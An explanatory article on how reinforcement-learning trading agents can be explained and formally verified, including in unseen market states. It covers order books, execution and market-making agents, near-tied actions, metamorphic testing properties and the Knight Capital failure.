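# Explaining and verifying reinforcement-learning trading agents in market states they have not seen

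## Order books, reinforcement learning and the question of unseen markets

A reinforcement-learning trading agent is a program that learns by trial and error which orders to send to a financial market. Its developers decide what it observes, which orders it may send and how to score the results, but training produces the rule it uses to choose orders. This rule, called the policy, is usually a neural network that takes in a description of the market and returns an order.

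Brokers have reason to want such agents because learning could replace much of the work of writing trading algorithms by hand. Algorithms already made most of the small-scale decisions in share and futures trading by 2018, according to *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* (Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues, 2018), a short paper from J.P. Morgan's electronic trading team for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The logic of a traditional algorithm often filled tens of thousands of lines of hand-written code, with many layers of special cases. But an engineer cannot read a neural network line by line, and the network will eventually meet market conditions that were absent from its training.

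### The order book

Many exchanges use a limit order book, a list of waiting buy and sell orders sorted by price and then by arrival time. The numbers in the small book below come from *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025). Prices are in ticks, the smallest price step the exchange allows, and quantities are in lots, the units in which the asset trades.

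| Price | Lots waiting to buy | Lots waiting to sell |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | | 6 |
| 102 | | 5 |
| 101 | | 2 |
| 100 | 3 | |
| 99 | 4 | |
| 98 | 6 | |

The bid is the highest price anyone offers to pay, here 100. The ask is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell, here 101. The spread is the gap between them (one tick), and the mid-price is the point halfway between them (100.5).

A limit order states the worst price its owner will accept. Suppose a trader submits a limit order to buy 2 lots at 100. No seller is offering at 100, so the order joins the queue behind the 3 lots already there. It stays in the queue until a seller fills it or the trader cancels it, so it may never trade.

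A market order trades at once. An order to sell two lots takes two of the three lots at 100 and leaves one. An order to sell five lots takes all three at 100 and two more at 99, for an average price of 99.6. This larger order lowers the best bid to 99 and doubles the spread.

A single limit order can trade in part and leave the rest in the book. If a trader places an order to buy 4 lots at 101 and only 2 are on offer at that price, the trader buys those 2. The other 2 lots join the book as the new bid at 101, and the ask moves up to 102. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives an example in which an order for 2,000 Microsoft shares at $24.08 leaves 300 unfilled, and those 300 become the new bid. The filled part trades at the prices of the waiting orders, so the buyer can pay less than the limit.

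The queues also carry information about where the price may go. Queue imbalance compares the quantity at the bid, *n*_b, with the quantity at the ask, *n*_a:

*I* = (*n*_b − *n*_a) / (*n*_b + *n*_a)

Queue imbalance runs from −1 to 1, and in the book above it is (3 − 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.2, a mild sign of buying pressure. Gould and Bonart (2015), in *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book*, tested it on ten heavily traded Nasdaq stocks over all of 2014. Compared with a model that ignored imbalance, it improved predictions of the direction of the next mid-price move by about 50–60% for stocks whose tick is large relative to their price, and by 10–30% for the others. An agent therefore has good reason to condition its orders on the queues. But its own waiting orders are part of those queues, and other traders respond to them.

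A pension fund that sold its whole holding of a stock in one market order would use up the highest bids in the book and have to sell the rest at lower and lower prices. Its broker instead splits the large order, called a metaorder or parent order, into many small child orders. The selling still tends to push the price down. A price change caused by a trader's own trading is called market impact. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, measured it across eight years of Tokyo Stock Exchange records and found that average impact grows with roughly the square root of the quantity traded.

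### Three tasks for a learning agent

Researchers call the task of splitting up a metaorder optimal execution. The agent must buy or sell a fixed quantity within a fixed time. Trading everything immediately causes a large market impact, while trading very slowly reduces the impact but gives the price longer to move against the agent for unrelated reasons. Model-free reinforcement learning learns without a model of how the market behaves. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2024) traces its first use on this problem to work by Nevmyvaka and colleagues in 2006.

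A market maker keeps offers to buy and offers to sell in the book at the same time and earns the spread when both trade. The danger is that traders keep selling to it while the price falls, leaving it with a growing inventory that is losing value. Chan and Shelton applied reinforcement learning to this task in 2001. Their agent observed its inventory, the spread and the order imbalance, and set the prices and sizes of its own offers. It was rewarded for profit, low inventory and market quality.

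Other agents take positions. *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Trading Systems* (Felizardo, Costa and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest version, in which the agent chooses between long (it gains if the price rises), short (it gains if the price falls) and neutral. Portfolio agents instead choose weights across many assets. In the related task of hedging, the agent trades to offset the risk of contracts its owner already holds. J.P. Morgan's "deep hedging" engine, the subject of the Risk.net article *JP Morgan quants are building deep hedging 2.0*, learns from data how to hedge books of derivatives and allows for transaction costs.

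### Execution as a decision process

Reinforcement learning models each of these tasks as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward after each action. For example, Cheridito and Weiss's execution agent sells a given number of lots in 150 seconds and makes ten decisions, one every 15 seconds.

The state is what the agent observes when it decides. Here it includes the best prices, the quantities at the first few price levels, recent order flow, the time, the lots still to sell, and the queue position of each of the agent's orders. An action divides the remaining lots between a market order, limit orders at several prices and a reserve held out of the book. Suppose the agent has 5 lots left, all among the sell orders in the table above. It might cancel two of these orders, sell 2 lots with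 a market order, and leave one lot each at 101, 102 and 103. The number of possible actions grows quickly with the number of orders and prices.

The transition rule covers everything that other traders might do next. Nobody can write it down for a real market, so the agent learns from samples. Calling the process "Markov" adds the strong assumption that, given the present state and action, earlier history makes no difference to what follows. Felizardo and colleagues point out that past prices alone do not contain enough information to satisfy this assumption, though researchers commonly proceed as if they did. An agent that sees only past prices can therefore face two situations that look identical but require different orders.

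Cheridito and Weiss calculate the reward for each interval by taking the cash from that interval's sales, subtracting what the same lots would have fetched at the initial bid, and dividing by the size of the original order. For an order of 5 lots and an initial bid of 100, selling two lots at 100 gives a reward of 0, and selling one lot at 101 gives 0.2. If time runs out and the agent has to sell the last two at 98, the reward is −0.8. The total is −0.6, an average loss of six tenths of a tick per lot relative to the initial bid.

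A policy, written π(*a*|*s*), gives the probability of each action *a* in each state *s*. Three quantities measure how good its choices are:

- The state value *V*(*s*) is the expected total reward from state *s* onwards if the agent follows its policy.
- The action value *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the expected total if the agent takes action *a* now and follows its policy afterwards.
- The advantage is the difference, *A*(*s*,*a*) = *Q*(*s*,*a*) − *V*(*s*).

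Imagine that near the deadline a market order has an action value of −0.2 and waiting has an action value of −0.6. If the policy chooses each half the time, the state value is −0.4. The market order then has an advantage of +0.2 and waiting has an advantage of −0.2. Training adjusts the network so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable. (Many formulations also multiply later rewards by a discount factor below one. This short task has no need of it.)

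All three quantities are averages over the possible future paths of one particular market, and the agent estimates them from the states it visited. An unseen state is one absent from training, whether it lies between familiar states or far outside them. The network always returns an order, even in an unseen state, where no experience has corrected its output.

An agent can encounter unseen market states even without a crash. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, Ma and Huang (2025) point out that developers commonly train agents on historical data, in which the agent's own trades do not affect prices. Once the agent trades for real, its orders move the market and the transition rule changes. Ma and Huang therefore define *Q* and *V* by the worst case over a set of possible transition rules, shaped so that buying pushes prices up and selling pushes them down. This makes the agent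 more cautious, but only about the markets in that set.

### How J.P. Morgan's team stated the problem

In 2018 Bacoyannis and colleagues were running the second generation of a learned engine for placing limit orders. They trained separate policies for narrow jobs, such as placing an aggressive order or a passive one, and then trained longer-term policies to combine them. Their paper contrasts this approach with two established ones in quantitative finance. Both build a model of the market, simple in the earlier approach and opaque in the later one, and use its output to make decisions. A learning agent learns to tell good decisions from bad without such a model. The difficulty, they wrote, is to understand and explain those decisions and to ensure "sensible actions in all, including hypothetical, environments".

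The team trained its agents in simulated markets, which it acknowledged could not reproduce every property of real ones. Good results in the simulator were therefore evidence about one hypothetical market, and the real market was bound to differ from it.

The paper also borrows a legal distinction between acts that are *malum in se*, bad in themselves, and acts that are *malum prohibitum*, bad because someone has forbidden them. It uses the first term for acts that lead to bad outcomes, which the agent can learn to avoid. For example, a large market order in a thin book costs money, which lowers the reward, so training makes the order less likely. The second term covers breaking rules such as a client's requirement that purchases and sales stay roughly equal in value, or a regulator's ban on orders meant to mislead other traders. Breaking such a rule may cost the agent nothing and may even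 be profitable, so the agent cannot learn the rule from its environment and history, and developers have to supply it.

More training therefore does not make up for a missing prohibition. Nor does it teach the agent to avoid every harmful act, because the agent learns only from bad outcomes that occurred during training. If the order book was never thin in training, the agent has not learned what a large market order does to a thin book.

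These concerns were also regulatory. The team noted that in some regions trading algorithms must behave in predictable, controllable and explainable ways and must not disrupt orderly markets. Glukhov made the same point at a conference in Lisbon in May 2018, where he presented LOXM, the bank's order-placement agent. Informa Connect's *The latest in LOXM* (2018) quotes him as wanting to explain the agent to clients and regulators and to "prove that the algos won't disrupt the markets". He added that it would not be enough to tell them that this is simply what the trained machine does.

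The bank later dropped a learned system, separate from the 2018 order-placement engine, partly on these grounds. According to the Risk.net article *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos*, the bank phased out a neural network for currency execution that it had launched in 2019. It cited complexity and problems with interpreting data, and turned to simpler models that it could more easily explain to clients.

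### Explaining and verifying

Glukhov's remark contains two separate demands. One is to explain the agent's behavior, which means answering questions such as "why did the agent send this order?" The answer might be that little time remained and the queues pointed to a falling price. Explanations can also be broader. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they try to explain a single action, a particular sequence of actions, or the policy as a whole.

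Verifying an agent means determining whether it will ever send a particular order. This requires a property, a precise statement of what the agent must or must not do over a stated set of states. For example, a property might state that the agent never sends more than half its remaining lots as a market order when the spread exceeds five ticks and more than a minute remains. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the general form. Let *f* be the policy, *X* the set of states in question and *Y* the set of forbidden outputs. The policy violates the property exactly when some state *x* in *X* gives an output *f*(*x*) in *Y*. A verifier searches for such a state and either returns one as a counterexample or proves that none exists.

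Testing gives a weaker guarantee than proof, because even after a million sampled states without a violation, the agent could still violate the property in a state that was not sampled. A proof covers every state in *X*, including those that no market has yet produced. It does not cover states outside *X*, and in this basic form it concerns one decision at a time. Ten orders can each satisfy the property and together still move the price a long way. Ruling that out requires a model of the market, so that the agent and the market can be analysed together over time.

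Verification depends on explanation because people have to choose which properties to check, and a verifier cannot detect that they have asked about the wrong states. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) calls the design of queries that cover all risks an open problem, and its experiments instead use 500 random queries per environment. If an explanation shows that an execution agent relies heavily on queue imbalance, its developers know to check what the agent does when the imbalance is extreme or when another trader has faked it. Interpretability can also make verification faster. In the same experiments, verification time fell exponentially as neural networks became more interpretable, with size as one of the measures of interpretability.

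Explanation needs verification just as much, because an account of one order, however convincing, describes only one state. "It sells quickly because time is short" sounds like a general rule, but the agent may sell slowly when the spread is wide, and only a check over the whole set of states can settle whether it does. Some researchers now combine the two tasks. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) uses formal checking to pick out the states that satisfy a safety property, then examines how the policy's network works internally on those states. Counterexamples also need explaining. When a verifier finds a forbidden order, developers have the state and the output, but they still have to work out why the policy chose that order before they can tell whether a repair will hold in nearby states.

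## Why a policy that chooses orders is hard to read

To explain why a policy chose a particular order, a developer needs to know what the agent observed, what else it could have done, and how much better or worse the alternatives would have been. Each of these is hard to establish in an order book.

### A book with no fixed size

The queue at each price level can be empty or very long. Bacoyannis and colleagues point out that the market state therefore has a high and variable dimension, and each state can develop into an almost unlimited number of others. A standard neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, so developers have to summarize the book before the agent sees it. One summary that Bacoyannis and colleagues cite keeps 40 numbers, the price and quantity at each of ten levels on each side.

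The agent's own waiting orders raise the same difficulty. Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, describe each order by its price level, queue position and size. In a plain list, adding new orders can move an old one from the second slot to the fourth, so the network receives the same information through different inputs. They instead pass each order through a small network and average the results at each price level, so the result does not depend on how the orders are listed. But these averages are learned quantities with no plain meaning, unlike "spread" or "time left", and a person who inspects the policy sees them instead of the orders.

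### Counting the possible actions

A chess or Go player makes one move at a time, while a trading agent can send several orders at once, so its possible actions multiply quickly. In an example from Cheridito and Weiss, a market maker has five lots to place and uses three price levels on each side of the book. Each lot can go to one of nine places: a market buy, a market sell, three levels of buy orders, three levels of sell orders, or a reserve outside the book. One lot would give nine possible actions. Two lots would give 45, because both can go to the same place (9 ways) or to different places (36 ways). In general, *M* lots and *K* levels per side give C(*M* + 2*K* + 2, *M*) allocations, where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* items from *n*. The market maker's five lots therefore give 1,287 allocations.

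| Lots | Levels per side | Places for each lot | Possible allocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 45 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 | 1,287 |
| 10 | 3 | 9 | 43,758 |
| 5 | 10 | 23 | 80,730 |

The network produces a probability distribution over the fractions to put in each place. The agent draws one set of fractions, multiplies them by five and rounds to whole lots. If the draw gives 0.49 to one place and 0.51 to another, they are due 2.45 and 2.55 lots. Each gets two lots, and the fifth goes to the place with the larger remainder. If the two fractions were swapped, the fifth lot would go to the other place. Because the network does not score the 1,287 allocations one by one, a developer who asks why the fifth lot went where it did will find no ranked list of alternatives.

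Developers can shorten the list of actions. In *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, Moret and Lillo (2026) gave a simulated market maker six choices, each a pair of price offsets for one buy order and one sell order. When buying and selling were balanced, adding three more pairs barely changed average profit, and the agent chose the new pairs only 10.3% of the time. When the balance kept shifting, the agent with nine choices did worse in training than the agent with six. A short list can therefore help both the reader and the agent, although this market maker never had to choose order sizes because every order was for one unit.

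### Thousands of decisions and a late result

Bacoyannis and colleagues count about 40 steps in a game of chess and about 200 in a game of Go. An agent that reconsiders its orders every second makes 3,600 decisions an hour. If it can choose from only six actions each time, the number of possible action sequences in that hour has about 2,800 digits.

A reader also can't judge the orders one at a time. A purchase at 101 looks bad if the price falls to 99 an hour later, but excellent if the price closes at 105. Bacoyannis and colleagues call this "non-local optimality", meaning that the choices that look best at each moment may not add up to the best result for the day. A profitable order is also weak evidence of a good decision, because the price may have risen for reasons unrelated to anything the agent observed.

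Developers can give the agent feedback sooner. Suppose a market maker buys one lot at 100 when the mid-price is 100.5. If the reward counted only cash, the agent would receive −100 now and nothing more until it sold. Cheridito and Weiss add the change in the value of the inventory, so the agent receives +0.5 at once, and −1 if the mid-price then falls to 99.5. (This example leaves out their penalty for holding inventory and a scaling factor.) The added terms cancel over the episode, so the best policy stays the same. The reward reflects the fall when it happens, but it still does not show whether the loss came from bad luck or a bad purchase.

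Even an observer with perfect knowledge of the market could not tell whether a single decision was wrong. In *When Is Inaction a Mistake?*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained 50 policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. In their simulated market, a hidden signal predicted returns, the agents saw that signal mixed with equally strong noise, and every change of position cost money. They then computed a near-optimal reference policy and looked for states where the reference policy would trade but the learned policy did nothing.

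Compared with a reference policy that could use the signal's history, 49 of the 50 policies missed a substantial share of the available gains. The number fell to 38 when the researchers limited the comparison to what the agents could currently observe. They then changed single decisions to the recommended trade and let the original policy continue afterwards. In cases that made up 99.3% of the missed gains, the recommended trade now did worse than doing nothing. But replacing the whole policy with a rule built from the same recommendations improved the results for all 50.

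The two findings are compatible because an action value *Q*(*s*,*a*) includes the rewards from everything the policy does later. A recommended purchase may pay off only if the agent also sells at the right time, which the original policy may not do. Whether an order was a mistake therefore depends on which decisions are assumed to follow it.

### Near-ties

Many of an agent's options are worth almost the same. One reason is that each decision lasts such a short time. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024), in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, set out the mathematics. If the agent commits to action *a* for a time *h* and then returns to its policy, then for small *h*

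*Q*(*s*,*a*) − *V*(*s*) ≈ *h* · *c*(*s*,*a*)

where *c* does not depend on *h*. The gap between two actions therefore shrinks in proportion to the time between decisions. If waiting beats selling by 0.6 ticks when the agent commits for a minute, it beats selling by only about 0.01 ticks when the agent commits for a second. An estimation error of 0.05 ticks would leave the ranking intact in the first case and could easily reverse it in the second.

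The result assumes that the state changes continuously and that rewards depend only on the state. A market order that crosses a wide spread costs money immediately, however soon the next decision comes, so its value can stay well below the value of waiting. Near-ties are more likely between milder choices, such as leaving an order at 101 or moving it to 102.

A near-tie between two orders usually does little harm to profit. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) points out that an agent loses almost nothing by confusing two actions of almost equal value. The costly errors come when the gap in value and the noise are both large and of similar size. But near-ties are a serious problem for anyone trying to understand the agent's choices. A tiny change in one queue can change which order the agent picks, and a true explanation may be that it had hardly any reason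 to prefer either. A permitted order and a forbidden one can also be nearly tied if the reward does not reflect the ban.

Training can flip such choices. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learned Atari games and found that a single training update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. Late in training, when scores had stopped changing, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. A learning method that widens the gaps between action values substantially reduced the switching, which suggests that small gaps are part of the cause. If trading agents behave the same way, two versions of a policy saved minutes apart could earn the same profit but send different orders in the same state.

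A policy can also be jagged because it has learned noise. Hudson River Trading's *Intern Spotlight* (2026) describes an agent that received forecasts of short-term price moves and traded towards a target position during the day. When the agent was trained with soft actor-critic, small changes in the state could produce large changes in the order. Plots of the policy showed spikes with no clear explanation, most likely caused by overfitting to random patterns in the training data. Training with another algorithm, PPO, gave much cleaner boundaries between the states where the agent traded and those where it waited.

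### States the agent seldom visits

An agent's orders help determine which states it will meet. If it sells quickly at the start, it will rarely reach the last minute with most of its order unsold, so it will learn little about what to do in that situation. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a related danger for bots that learn by imitating recorded trades. Once a bot's orders push the market away from the recorded states, its errors compound, and it has no reward signal to correct them.

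*A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* (Dicks and Gebbie, 2022) shows how uneven experience affects a policy. Its agents had to sell a block of shares in a simulated market whose other traders reacted to the sales. The researchers calibrated this market to one day of trading in a single stock on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange. Each agent used a table instead of a neural network. The table held an estimated value for every action in every state, so anyone could look up what the agent would do.

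Four variables defined the state: the time left, the shares left, the spread, and the quantity waiting at the best bid. The researchers divided each variable into five bins for three of the agents and ten for the other three, giving 625 or 10,000 possible states. Each agent started from a schedule of equal market orders and could multiply each order by one of nine values, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. Training ran for 1,000 episodes of about 430 decisions each. If those decisions were spread evenly, the agent would try each state-action pair about 76 times with five bins and fewer than five times with ten.

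The agents visited some states far more often than others. About 60% of the spread observations fell in the narrowest bin. The agents never reached some combinations, such as a nearly complete sale at the start. By the end of training, the agents with small tables had found most of the states they were likely to meet, while those with large tables were still finding new ones.

All six agents learned to sell faster, on average, when they had more shares or less time left, which makes sense. A sensible seller would also trade more when the spread is narrow and many buyers are waiting, but only one of the three agents with small tables clearly learned this. The agents with large tables instead sold more when the spread was wide and few buyers were waiting.

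Dicks and Gebbie suggest that the large orders in the wide-spread states of the large table may remain because training was incomplete, rather than because the agent had found a hidden advantage in wide spreads. All the agents began by selling too much and gradually learned to sell less. They visited the narrow-spread states most often and so corrected those first, while the wide-spread states still held the old, excessive orders. The problem did not show up in profits, because agents with large and small tables earned about the same from blocks of equal size.

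### Markets the agent has not met

The Hudson River Trading project started from an easily read rule: trade steadily if the forecast is favorable, trade everything that remains if time is running out, and otherwise wait. The learned policies made more money than this rule at every level of forecast accuracy tested. But Hudson River Trading reports that noisy rewards, imperfect signals and incomplete observations made it hard to learn behavior that carries over to unseen conditions. Starting the training episodes from random states made the agent explore more but did not stop the overfitting. Adding memory to the PPO agent raised profit but made its orders harder to read, since they then depended on earlier observations as well as the current one. The learned agents also sometimes failed to reach their target position on new data.

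An agent's inputs may not show that market conditions have changed. Moret and Lillo trained a market maker in a simulated market where incoming market orders were equally likely to buy or sell. It observed the spread, the queues at the first two price levels on each side, and its own inventory. They then tested it in a market where the probability of a buy order changed from time to time, ranging from 20% to 80%. In an example run, the agent repeatedly hit its inventory limit of eight units and suffered large losses. Across many runs, its average profit fell as periods of mostly buying or mostly selling grew longer. Each snapshot of the order book could look ordinary during such a period because the change was in the sequence of orders, which the agent did not observe. A second agent, trained in the shifting market, also received a running estimate of the direction of the order flow and a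 measure of its own position in the queues. It made a profit on average, though the experiment does not separate the effects of the new inputs and the new training.

Other unseen markets are easy for a trading policy to handle. In *Does a Trading Policy Need to Know What It Trades?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained a policy to decide when to wait in the queue and when to trade at once, using 2019 data on 954 Nasdaq stocks. They then tested it, unchanged, on thousands of other stocks in 2020–21 and 2025–26. Its costs were within 0.015 spreads per share of those of a policy whose training data included the test stock. Tran and Yu warn that this comparison is weak evidence, because any one stock made up only about 0.05% of that data. They put more weight on the finding that a policy trained on the test stock alone did no better.

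The policy measured the market in units of each stock's recent trading rate, trade size, spread and tick, and in those units a new stock can look much like a familiar one. But none of the market descriptions that Tran and Yu tested let a policy handle a range of spreads absent from its training. A new stock with an ordinary spread can therefore differ less from the agent's training data than a familiar stock does on a day when its spread is wider than any in that data.

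## What counts as sensible behaviour in a market that has not happened

A market can be new to an agent in several ways, and a policy that works in one case may fail in another. An agent that has to buy 1,000 shares within ten minutes can illustrate the differences. Every ten seconds, it cancels any order still waiting and observes the quantity left, the time left, the spread and the queue imbalance. It then decides how many shares to buy immediately with a market order and how many to bid for with a limit order at the best bid. In this example, the spread never exceeded six ticks during training.

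### Five ways for a market to be new

The mildest case is a new combination of familiar values. For example, an agent may often have had 900 shares left to buy, and often had one minute left, but never both at once, because it always bought steadily. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes such combinations from interpolation between familiar values and from extrapolation beyond them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution* (2006), Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns filled in many of the missing combinations. They trained an execution agent on a year of Nasdaq order-book records, and for each recorded state of the book they tried every level of quantity left with every level of time left, so the agent practised with a nearly full order and almost no time. This method could not supply states of the book that were missing from the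 records.

Values beyond the training range are the easiest to detect. If the spread reaches 15 ticks, a simple program can compare it with the training maximum of six and raise an alarm. The same program would miss the new combination described above, because each number is within its usual range.

In a new regime, all four numbers can look ordinary while the market moves differently from one state to the next, as it did when Moret and Lillo's market maker met long runs of buying or selling. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) is more encouraging. Its execution policy, trained with two simulator parameters set to 0.7 and 0.85, consistently beat the best benchmark, by up to 27%, when both parameters varied between 0.5 and 1. But the tests all used versions of one simulator, and a real market can change in ways that neither parameter represents. Its rules can also be different,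 and according to *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), an agent trained on messages from one exchange can overfit that exchange's fees and queue priority.

The agent's own orders can also create new conditions. If it buys 400 shares at once, sellers may withdraw or raise their prices, and the resulting order book may be unlike any in the training data. Nevmyvaka and colleagues assumed during training that the agent's orders did not affect later order books. In their tests, the agent's trades did use up waiting orders, but the other traders' orders still came from historical records, so those traders could not respond to the agent.

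New strategic traders pose a harder problem because they look for patterns in the agent's own behavior, whereas ordinary market reactions may follow a stable pattern that the agent can learn. A trader who notices that the agent buys every ten seconds can buy just beforehand and sell to it at a higher price. If the developers then vary the timing, the trader can look for another pattern. Past data cannot represent such a trader well, because the trader's behavior depends on the policy under test. Marzari and colleagues note that strategic opponents fundamentally change what a verification result means and how hard it is to obtain.

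### States that cannot occur

Some states are absent from the training data because they cannot occur. A single order book cannot show a bid of 102 and an ask of 101 during normal trading, because the exchange would already have matched the two orders. A bid on one exchange can, however, briefly exceed the ask on another. The example agent also cannot have 400 shares left with the full ten minutes to go. A strange order in an impossible state is not evidence against the policy, so developers should leave these states out of their checks.

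Mathematical models can include impossible states. The order-book model in Leclère, Ouazzani Chahdi and colleagues (2026), *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes*, allows queues to contain a negative number of shares. Marzari and colleagues describe a similar problem for agents with memory. An approximate check may include memory contents that no real sequence of observations could produce, and so return false counterexamples. Developers should exclude a state only if arithmetic or the exchange's rules make it impossible. Excluding states because they are absent from past data would also remove the new markets that developers want to check.

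Impossible inputs can still reach the agent through a fault, such as a broken data feed that reports a bid above the ask. The sensible response is then to stop trading, and ordinary code can catch the error before the policy receives the numbers.

### Observing a condition, imposing it and replaying a day

Suppose developers want to know how the agent performs when the spread is wide. They could test it on past minutes with wide spreads, but those minutes probably also had thin queues and fast-moving prices, so a poor result would not show that the spread was the cause. They could instead widen the spread in a simulator and keep everything else the same. This isolates the effect of the spread, but it may produce a market that seldom occurs.

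In *DiffLOB*, Wang and Ventre (2026) trained models to generate order-book paths for Amazon, Apple and Google shares. Each model receives the last 32 seconds of the book and chosen values for the future trend, volatility, liquidity and order-flow imbalance. Wang and Ventre describe choosing these values as an intervention, but in training they calculated them from the same future path that the model had to generate. The model therefore learned which paths accompany high volatility, which is closer to observing volatility than to imposing it. It can generate volatile markets for testing, but it cannot by itself show what would have happened if an outside event had made a calm market volatile.

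Another kind of question is what would have happened on a particular past day if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the agent bought 300 shares at 10:05 yesterday and the price rose by three ticks. A fresh simulation without the purchase might show a fall of two ticks, which would suggest a market impact of five ticks. But part of that difference may arise because the other traders, by chance, acted differently in the simulation. Leclère and colleagues therefore keep the market's underlying randomness the same and change only the agent's orders. If the price still rises by two ticks without the purchase, the impact was one tick. Historical records do not reveal all of this randomness, so the method produces a distribution of alternative paths that fit what happened, instead of a single answer.

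A counterfactual explanation needs none of this reconstruction, because it changes the state and looks only at the policy's next order.

### Checking without a right answer

In software testing, an "oracle" is a procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct. A tester can check a sorting program by seeing whether its list is in order. But nobody knows whether the buying agent should take 120 shares or 150 when the spread is 15 ticks, partly because the answer depends on what the market and the agent do next. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) discuss this difficulty, usually called the oracle problem, in their paper on *Gimitest*, a tool for testing learned policies.

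Average performance is a poor substitute for an oracle because it can hide bad behaviour in rare conditions. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) points out that existing methods train a single policy to do best on average across all market conditions. If one condition makes up 1% of the training data and costs the agent ten extra ticks per share, the average cost rises by only 0.1 ticks per share. Similar results in training and testing don't show that an agent behaves sensibly either. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent that acts at random is likely to do as well in testing as in training.

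Developers may still know how two outputs should be related. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that calculates factorials. Whatever the program returns for *n*, its answer for *n* + 1 should be *n* + 1 times as large. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation. For a program *P* and inputs *x* and *y*, it has the form

*r*_in(*x*, *y*) ⇒ *r*_out(*P*(*x*), *P*(*y*))

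This means that if the inputs are related in a certain way, the outputs must also be related in a certain way. Gross and colleagues give the example of an agent that lands a spaceship and should use more thrust when gravity is stronger. Likewise, the buying agent should not buy less urgently when it has less time.

If the relation is right, a violation proves that the program has a fault. A faulty program can still pass, however. For example, a factorial program that always returned zero would satisfy the relation.

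### Five properties for the buying agent

The properties below combine fixed limits with metamorphic relations. The thresholds of 30 seconds and 10% are only illustrations.

| Property | Requirement | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity limit | The agent never orders more shares than it has left to buy. | One decision |
| Spread rule | It sends no market order when the spread exceeds ten ticks, unless less than 30 seconds remain. | One decision |
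| Urgency rule | If only the time left falls, its market order never gets smaller. | Two single decisions, compared |
| Mirror rule | If buying and selling swap places in the market, they swap places in its orders. | Two single decisions, compared |
| Volume cap | Its purchases never exceed 10% of the shares traded in any minute. | A trajectory |

Developers can check the first four properties with the policy alone, by choosing states and looking at the orders it returns. To check the volume cap, they also need a market. Suppose the agent sends six market orders of 40 shares in a minute when 2,000 shares trade in total. Each order is 2% of the volume, but together they make up 12%. The agent cannot reliably stay under the cap by itself, because its four inputs include neither the market's volume nor its own recent purchases.

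The quantity limit on each order also keeps the total over the whole trajectory at or below 1,000 shares, provided the agent's count of the quantity left is correct and its cancellations take effect in time. An incorrect count breaks this guarantee, as happened at the U.S. broker Knight Capital in 2012, according to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

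Knight used an automated router, with no learning involved, to split parent orders into child orders. An old function in the router used a count of filled shares as its signal to stop. Knight moved that count to another part of the code in 2005 without retesting the function. On August 1, 2012, a mistake in installing new software activated the old function. In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into trades of more than 397 million shares, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume while the price moved by over 10%.

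The example agent could fail in the same way. If a fault kept its quantity left at 1,000, it could buy 50 shares at each of its 60 decisions and end with 3,000 shares, although every order satisfied the quantity limit. Developers therefore also need to check the total against the exchange's own reports of trades.

Waiting orders can cause a similar error. Suppose the agent has 1,000 shares left to buy and an order for 300 of them in the book. If its request to cancel that order arrives too late and it also sends a market order for 1,000, the agent could buy 1,300 shares in total. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits that did not count outstanding orders.

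### When the property is wrong

When an agent violates a property, the property may be what needs correcting. A ten-tick spread is unusually wide for some stocks but normal for others, so the spread rule needs a threshold that suits the stock. The sellers trained by Nevmyvaka and colleagues priced their limit orders more aggressively when the spread was wide, because the buyers' prices were further away. Adding the spread to the inputs reduced trading costs by about a further 8%. The spread rule bans only market orders, but a broader rule against aggressive pricing at wide spreads would have treated this useful behaviour as a fault. The same experiments support the urgency rule better, since the policies for all three stocks became more aggressive as time ran out.

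To check the mirror rule, developers need a policy that can also sell and that takes the side of the order as an extra input. They could compare a buyer facing an imbalance of 0.4 with a seller facing −0.4, keeping quantity, time and spread the same. If the buyer sends a market order for 60 shares, the seller should also send a market order for 60 shares.

This symmetry can fail if the seller does not own the shares. Short selling means selling borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. From 1938 to 2007, a U.S. rule generally allowed a short sale only above the last traded price, or at that price if the most recent change had been upward. Buyers faced no matching restriction. Other rules require brokers to mark short sales and locate shares to borrow, and the SEC (2013) charged Knight with violating these as well. The mirror rule should therefore apply only when buyers and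 sellers face the same restrictions.

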